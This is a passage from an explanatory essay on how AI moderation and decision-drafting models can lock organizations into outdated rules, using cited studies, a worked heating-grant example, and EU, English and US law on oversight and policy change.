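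Some newer models leave out the written reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that answers yes or no to a question about a post, such as whether it promotes violence. The paper measures accuracy with F1, a score that is high only if a model catches most violations and flags few acceptable posts. On harm categories defined differently from those in its training, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large as Shieldstral. However, language models wrote the test posts, and the test mostly required distinguishing between kinds of harm, such as physical violence and kidnapping. Real policies also contain exceptions, which may be harder to apply.

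### One rule change in both systems

Suppose a gaming forum has always banned posts about cheating and has trained a classifier on 20,000 of its moderators' decisions, including 4,000 removals of such posts. The forum then decides to allow posts about cheats for single-player games, where cheating harms nobody else. The classifier keeps removing them. The old posts are labeled only "removed," so someone has to reread all 4,000 to find the ones about single-player games, which takes about 67 hours at one post a minute. The forum then has to relabel those posts, retrain the classifier and test it.

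If the forum uses a model that reads the policy, an administrator can add a sentence to it, and the new rule applies to the next post. But the sentence may not settle every case. Many games have both a single-player and an online mode, and the forum hasn't said what to do about a cheat that works in both.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of a rule change on 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Moderators rated each post for hostility between men and women on a four-level scale from safe to high risk. Experts then wrote four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person that don't generalize to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the correct rating of 10,000 posts.

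The table shows results averaged across the four levels. Precision is the share of posts given a particular rating that deserved it, and recall is the share of posts deserving that rating that received it.

| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the written policy | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on past labels | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
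| Vote among similar past cases, with updated labels | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model, which Lu and colleagues seem not to have retrained, lost 11 to 12 points but remained far more accurate than the model given the current policy, which was poor at the task from the start. The model given the policy was a mid-sized open model with no special training in moderation, so a stronger one might do better. Still, the result shows that a system that is easy to update can be less accurate than an outdated one.

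The third system, Lu and colleagues' own, finds the 16 posts most similar to a new one in a library of 40,000 past cases and takes a vote among those that are similar enough. The rule change required new labels but no retraining. If it affected a fifth of the library, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 cases. The test also favored systems that learn from labels, because the same group of moderators rated the library and the test posts, so a system that copied their habits was scored as correct.

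A large library can also contain less evidence than its size suggests if many of its cases are near-duplicates. When three quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, the system's average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Lu and colleagues warn that such cases can repeat the same labeling mistake and outweigh better ones.

### What past cases add to written rules

A model that follows only the written policy, like the one described in *SingGuard* (2026), may label risky content safe if no current rule covers it. Past decisions can fill some of the gaps in a policy, as Chen and Zhang found in *Case Law Grounding*. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, which discuss the coronavirus, video games and personal disputes, to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people who had seen toxic posts online rated the toxicity of social media posts. Chen and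 Zhang grouped these raters by whether they had been targets of toxic posts.

In one version of the task, participants worked from written guidelines. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which ones were precedents for the new case, and those precedents determined the decision. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as correct if it matched the community's moderation decision or the group's own ratings. In four of the five groups, people were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate with cases than with rules. When a language model did the same task, cases improved its accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 points in those four groups.

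The exception was the community about personal disputes, where neither gain was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts, which would leave less for past cases to clarify.

These gains appeared only when the precedents were binding, which left participants less room to use their own judgment. Participants also gave their own final answer after reviewing the cases, and in the four groups those answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on the rules.

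Past decisions can reveal norms that nobody wrote down. A forum might ban self-promotion, yet its moderators leave up a link to a member's own website if it answers someone's question. A model given only the written rule would remove the link, but it could learn the exception from past decisions. If the moderators go easy on their friends, however, the model could learn that favoritism too.

*Case Law Grounding* can't distinguish these two situations because it measures agreement with what the community or group had already decided. It also didn't test a change of rules. This may explain why past cases helped here but made strong models less accurate in the refund experiment, where annotators judged each request by the written policy alone. An organization that wants to keep its practices has more reason to use past cases than one that wants to change them.

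Past cases have no clear advantage over a sufficiently detailed written policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave models either Bluesky's full policy or ten past examples of each type of violation, along with some safe posts. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so this difference is too small to favor either method. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much, because the model had to process them again with every post. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy's category definitions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgments.

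Giving models the past violations most similar to each new post worked worse than giving them typical violations, because the models then flagged too many posts. One likely reason is that the examples all came from Bluesky's list of violations, so the models got no similar posts that Bluesky had allowed. A platform that wants to use precedents needs to keep a record of borderline posts it left up.

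### Whether models follow a changed policy

Editing a policy has no effect unless the model's decisions change too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 265 images and 28 policies. Models judged the same image under policies that required opposite answers. For instance, a medical policy might allow nudity for educational purposes, while a family policy bans it everywhere. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, so a model that always gave the same answer for an image would score zero.

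| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with fixed categories | 1.6% |

People got 89% of single questions right, so they would get about 79% of pairs right if their mistakes were independent. Newer general models may do better than the ones in the table, and the results cover only images. But they show that a model can be good at recognizing harmful content and still be bad at applying a particular rule to it.

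Training can improve this. Song and colleagues trained their model on matched pairs in which one policy allowed an image and another blocked it. Calvi and colleagues used a similar method for Shieldstral, pairing each text with one question whose answer was yes and another whose answer was no. In a test of one training stage, adding such examples raised Shieldstral's F1 on unfamiliar categories from 61.1% to 84.4%.

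Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, ran a similar test on text with two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model moderated health claims first without a policy, then under a strict policy that banned any claim without clear support from mainstream medicine. Under the policy, Mistral removed 82.9% of the false claims it had previously allowed, while Llama removed only 17.2% of those it had allowed. The effect of the same written policy can therefore vary widely between models.

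Barreto and colleagues' main figure for Llama is even lower, at 10.2%, but it includes true claims, which the strict policy also allowed, so those decisions should not have changed. The same problem affects their finding that fine-tuning a model on the new policy often made it less responsive. For example, after they fine-tuned Llama on a strict policy against offensive posts, most of the decisions that stayed the same were to allow harmless posts.

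### Habits that come from the supplier

A model that reads a platform's policy has also learned from past decisions, mostly ones made outside the platform. OpenAI developed the method behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments about how policies apply. Those experts' ideas of what counts as harassment, for instance, could influence decisions on a platform that never employed them. OpenAI also offers ready-made prompts containing policies for protecting teenagers, so a platform can get its rules and their interpretation from the same supplier.

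Two models can interpret the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and found that the models usually gave a post the same label. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma labeled some posts rude that Qwen labeled safe, and Qwen more often cited the policy's exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and often differed about which decision was better, so the policy didn't clearly favor either model. A platform that switches models may therefore change some of its moderation decisions even if its policy stays the same.

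A written policy may not override a model's earlier training. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model that Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Meta's extra training on fixed categories seems to have made the model worse at applying other organizations' categories.

Moderating from a written policy can move the source of lock-in from the organization's records to the supplier's model. A platform with its own classifier can relabel its data and retrain, even if that takes months. If a platform rents a model that keeps applying a new rule in the old way, it can reword the policy or change suppliers, but it may be unable to retrain the model. It could retrain a model with open weights, but it would then need labeled examples again.

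Moderators can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to look for misreadings of the policy, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not reflect the policy the model was given. Checking the decisions themselves is safer. The gaming forum could have its moderators judge a few hundred new posts about cheating under the revised rule, without seeing the model's answers, and then compare their decisions with the model's.

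## Ways to keep an organization able to change its decisions

An organization that checks its model's decisions after changing a rule may find that the model still applies the old one. If the model learns from the organization's records, most of those records also follow the old rule. One example shows which of several seemingly reasonable remedies work.

### One rule change, year by year

In a hypothetical example, a city office pays grants toward heating bills and has for years refused applicants who had no written lease. It then changes the rule to accept other proof of address, such as a letter from the landlord. The office has 100,000 old decisions about people without a lease, all refusals. It decides 10,000 more such cases a year, and all of these applicants qualify under the new rule.

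A model drafts each decision. Its input includes no dates or written policy, and it gives whichever answer is most common in its records. Caseworkers accept the draft unchecked in a fraction *a* of cases and apply the new rule themselves in the rest. All their decisions go into the records the model learns from.

While the model still drafts refusals, each year adds 10,000 × a refusals and 10,000 × (1 − a) approvals. Approvals therefore gain on refusals by 10,000 × (1 − 2a) a year, and they have to make up a gap of 100,000. The model switches to the new rule after

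10 / (1 − 2a) years.

If caseworkers ignore every draft, the model takes 10 years to switch. It takes about 17 years if they accept 20% of drafts and 50 years if they accept 40%. If they accept half or more, it never switches.

Deleting every record from before a rule change works only if caseworkers reject enough of the model's drafts. Suppose the new rule would approve 10,000 cases a year that the model, trained on the old records, still drafts as refusals. If caseworkers accept 20% of the drafts, the first year's records contain 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals. If they accept 80%, the numbers are reversed, and the model learns to refuse from the new records alone. Every later year then adds another 8,000 refusals and 2,000 approvals. Deleting the old records doesn't remove these refusals, because caseworkers signed them after the rule changed.

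Now suppose the office picks 5% of cases at random and hides the model's draft from the caseworker. This produces 500 decisions a year, all approvals. If the office trains the next model only on these decisions, that model will draft approvals, however many drafts caseworkers accept. Mixing the 500 decisions with the year's other records would not be enough to change the drafts, because if caseworkers accept 80% of drafts, the records would still contain 7,600 refusals and 2,400 approvals.

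How a decision was made therefore matters more than its date, because a decision from last week can still follow the old rule if a model drafted it. The office needs to record whether there was a draft, whether the caseworker saw it before deciding, and what the caseworker changed. Training only on drafts that caseworkers overrode would also work in this example, but in a real office people override only the mistakes they notice. Those records would leave out the mistakes they missed and all the drafts that were right, while a random sample would include both.

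A manager could also use the sample to spot the problem long before the next retraining, by comparing decisions made with and without a draft. In the first month, caseworkers would approve all of the roughly 42 cases they decided without a draft and refuse about 80% of the others.

If a draft saves ten minutes, deciding a sample of 500 cases a year without one takes about 83 more hours. The sample is also small enough that a type of case that comes up once in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in it. The office could use the sample to train the model on the new rule and keep using its older records for matters that the change did not affect.

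### Which assumptions drive the result

The 10 in the formula is the ratio of the backlog of 100,000 old decisions to the 10,000 new ones made each year. The model never switches if caseworkers accept half its drafts. That threshold depends mainly on the assumption that the model gives the most common answer, and it stays the same whatever the number of old or new decisions.

Suppose the model instead refuses at the rate found in its records, and the office trains it each year on only the previous year's decisions. With 80% of drafts accepted, the office refuses 80% of applicants in the first year, 64% in the second, 51% in the third and 41% in the fourth. Deleting old records therefore lowers the refusal rate, though slowly. If the office kept all its records, refusals would still make up more than half of them after 300 years.

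The example also assumes that caseworkers accept a fixed share of drafts, but they might check drafts more carefully just after a rule change than they do later. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that, until recently, research on excessive trust in automated advice came from fields such as aviation, not public administration. An office therefore can't safely borrow a figure from elsewhere, but it can estimate its own by comparing decisions made with and without drafts.

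Finally, caseworkers might misapply the new rule when they work alone. Years of practice may have taught them the old rule, or they may have learned it from the drafts, as people learned a model's bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. The sample still works in this example if more than half of the 500 decisions follow the new rule.

Showing the model the dates of past decisions would not change the result when caseworkers accept 80% of drafts, because most of the recent decisions are refusals too. A model that reads the written policy could avoid the problem if it follows that policy.

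### What other technical measures can do

The table shows when the model would start to draft approvals under each measure, if the office retrains it once a year.

| Measure | 20% of drafts accepted | 80% of drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records | After about 17 years | Never |
| Count each new record 20 times | First retraining | Never |
| Delete records from before the change | First retraining | Never |
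| Delete them, and correct the 5% of new refusals reversed on appeal | First retraining | Never |
| Relabel records from before the change | As soon as relabeling is done | As soon as relabeling is done |
| Train only on cases decided without a draft | First retraining | First retraining |

**Giving recent records extra weight** speeds up a switch to a new rule that is already under way. But the weight applies equally to new refusals and new approvals, so it can't help if most new decisions still follow the old rule. It can even speed up a feedback loop, as it did when Ensign and colleagues' patrol model gradually reduced the weight of old incidents.

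Weighting also wastes information. By a standard formula for unequally weighted samples, 100,000 records counted once and 10,000 counted 20 times each are about as informative as 22,000 equally weighted records. The model would learn less about rare types of cases, including many that the rule change may not affect.

**Relabeling old cases.** Relabeling means working out what the new rule would have required in each old case and changing the label to match. It is the only measure in the table that can work before the office has made any decisions under the new rule. Lu and colleagues' study of Xiaohongshu posts offers some support, because the system with updated labels lost far less accuracy after a rule change than the model trained on the old labels. The two systems also differed in other ways, so relabeling may not explain the whole gap.

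Relabeling all 100,000 cases at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. The office could instead relabel a random 500 and train only on those. The harder problem is that the files may not show which applicants could have provided a landlord's letter, since the old rule didn't require one. Relabeling suits changes that depend on facts already in the file, such as a later deadline.

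An organization can add **appeal reversals and dissents** to the training data. An appeal provides independent evidence about a decision if the reviewer looks at the case afresh, but few people appeal. If 5% of the 8,000 people wrongly refused each year appeal and win, correcting their records changes the totals from 8,000 refusals and 2,000 approvals to 7,600 refusals and 2,400 approvals. The office would need more than 3,000 reversals for approvals to outnumber refusals.

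The organization could count each of the 400 reversals 15 times when training the model, but people who appeal may have unusually strong cases or better advice. Their cases would then have too much influence on decisions about everyone else. Reversals may be more useful as a warning. If 400 people win appeals on the same ground in one year, a manager can see that caseworkers are not applying the new rule.

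A dissent, such as a caseworker's note disagreeing with a supervisor, has little effect on a model that learns the most common answer. But an office can keep these notes searchable for reviewers, much as Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* stayed available to later judges.

**Machine unlearning** is meant to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining the whole model. At best, the result matches a model that never learned from those records. Unlearning the 100,000 old refusals would therefore do no more than deleting them and retraining, and it would fail for the same reason when caseworkers accept 80% of drafts.

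It might not save much work either. One method divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This is efficient when one customer asks a company to delete a file, but the heating office's old refusals would probably be in every part, so the office would have to retrain every model. Faster methods adjust the weights directly, but the developer then has to check that the old behavior is gone. Ng and Dodgson's warning also applies, since a behavior can survive the removal of its original data if later records repeat it.

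**Training on outcomes.** Training a model on outcomes avoids copying past decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for companies that use AI to screen ideas for new products. The researchers argue that people who screen ideas together come to share unstated criteria for what looks promising. A new colleague can challenge those criteria in a meeting, but a model trained on the group's decisions applies them to every idea, and its answers look like principled judgments.

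For products that a company launched, De Freitas and colleagues would train the model on sales or other results. Rejected ideas have no sales, so for these they suggest having AI write the strongest case for each idea before people score it. They argue for this approach but do not test it. The study of the customer support assistant showed that a model trained partly on outcome labels can be useful, but did not compare it with a model trained only on what agents had done.

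Outcomes are less useful when an organization changes its goals. No later event can show whether people without a lease deserve heating grants, because that is a choice about whom to help. The office could use outcomes to answer a narrower question, such as how many of these applicants gave a false address. But it has always refused them, so it may have no way of knowing. It would have to approve some to find out, as a firm does when it uses exploration bonuses in hiring.

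### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, which include those that select university applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market or into use, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

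Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret this duty as applying to online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. A model trained only once can also be part of a feedback loop, and they think its developer may still have to address the loop under the article's first paragraph, which requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance. The heating office's model falls between these cases because it stays fixed for a year and then learns from new records. The article does not specify how often a system must update to count as continuing to learn.

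Under a regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

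*What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter guide to compliance from EU AI Regulation Decoded, suggests several responses to a feedback loop, including random exploration, an independent source of correct answers, and a documented decision to stop the system from learning. Stopping the heating office's model from learning would end the loop, but the model would then draft refusals for as long as the office used it.

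Under English law, a public body with discretion acts unlawfully if it "fetters" that discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider exceptions. A leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, a 1970 dispute over government grants for gas cylinders. The Board had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25 each. Lord Reid said that an authority dealing with many similar applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say."

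The Court of Appeal restated the principle in 2025 in a case about the Windrush Scheme, a program for long-settled Commonwealth migrants and their families. According to *Discretion restated* (2026), a note by the law firm Capsticks, the Home Office had refused a woman who did not meet the scheme's residence requirement and had declined to consider using its discretion. The court held that officials must be willing to consider whatever an applicant wants to say, although they may still refuse the application. The note warns against a "computer says no" approach in organizations that automate decisions.

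In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that an automated system may be unlawful if the official who holds the discretion does not oversee it. He says officials should be able to show that they oversaw the decision meaningfully. They should also have had the authority and competence to change it, and have considered all the relevant data. An office whose caseworkers accept 80% of drafts unchecked would struggle to show meaningful oversight.

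The law also gives weight to consistency. Sales writes that courts have sometimes recognized a right to have an application decided under a policy the state has adopted. If the heating office were in England, an applicant refused under the old rule could argue that the office had failed to follow its current policy, whatever its records showed. But somebody would have to bring the case, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has said that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinizing automated decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer.

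American law makes it fairly easy for a federal agency to abandon an old policy. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose after the broadcasting regulator ruled against Fox over isolated swearing at two awards ceremonies, although it had previously accepted similar language. The US Supreme Court held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing its position. The new policy must be lawful, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better. The agency does not have to convince a court that its new reasons are better than the old ones. It may also have to address earlier factual findings or the interests of people who relied on the old policy.

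The awareness requirement could matter if a retrained model began refusing applications that the agency used to approve. If no official had decided on the change, the agency would struggle to show that it had changed its position knowingly. But the ruling does not require agencies to look for outdated policies. Neither the American standard nor the English rule normally applies to a private bank or shop.

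### Who can change the system, and what happens next

Technical remedies require someone with the authority to order them, and the administrator who reported the St George's program had no such authority. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on how institutions keep control of AI, argues that both authority and a practical alternative are necessary. Tran describes two hypothetical hospitals. In one, a committee can order staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. In the other, switching systems would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that the current one is failing.

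The heating office could give the model **an owner**, one person with the power to suspend or retire it and the budget to replace it. Tran adds that the responsible body should give a reasoned response to evidence of a problem, and that others should be able to review that response. The owner should not be the person who built the system, because staff may accept the builder's reassurances too readily, as they did at St George's.

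Once a year, the office could **rehearse a rule change** by inventing one and applying it to a copy of the system. Staff might write 100 test cases whose answers should change and 100 whose answers should stay the same. The office would measure how long the copy takes to get nearly all of them right. This is the second test of lock-in, carried out before anyone's application depends on the result. In the example, the office would discover that the model still drafts refusals after annual retraining on all the office's records.

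The rehearsal should include caseworkers too. The office can give them test cases with drafts based on the old rule and count how many they correct. A notice about the new rule may not be enough, as Xu and colleagues found with AI agents.

Tran applies a similar standard to suppliers. A successful trial of moving to another system is better evidence that an organization can leave its supplier than a list of other vendors or a right to cancel the contract. Such preparation can reduce efficiency in the short term. Tran's review is conceptual and does not measure whether the preparation improves decisions.

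Staff need to remain able to decide cases unaided. Sales warns of "judgmental atrophy," in which officials who rely on a system gradually stop exercising their own judgment. Deciding the random sample without drafts keeps caseworkers in practice. If the office has 20 caseworkers, 500 cases a year gives each of them about two a month. That may not be enough to maintain their skills, and the rehearsal would help show whether it is.

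How the office presents drafts may also affect how often people accept them. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which people screening ideas received AI recommendations to pass or reject them. Adding written reasons made the screeners more likely to follow the recommendations, especially rejections, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. They also engaged less with the ideas, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases. Only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions compared with people working alone.

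This suggests hiding the model's reasons until a caseworker has decided, although the result may not carry over from product ideas to grant applications. Public bodies must sometimes give applicants reasons, and Sales notes that English courts are wary of reasons officials supply only after a challenge. A caseworker who can't see the model's reasons has to write their own, which takes longer but records what a person thought.

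Retiring the model also requires spare staff time. If a draft saves ten minutes a case, deciding all 10,000 cases without drafts would take about 1,670 more hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time caseworker. An office that has already cut that job would face a growing backlog as soon as the owner switched the model off.
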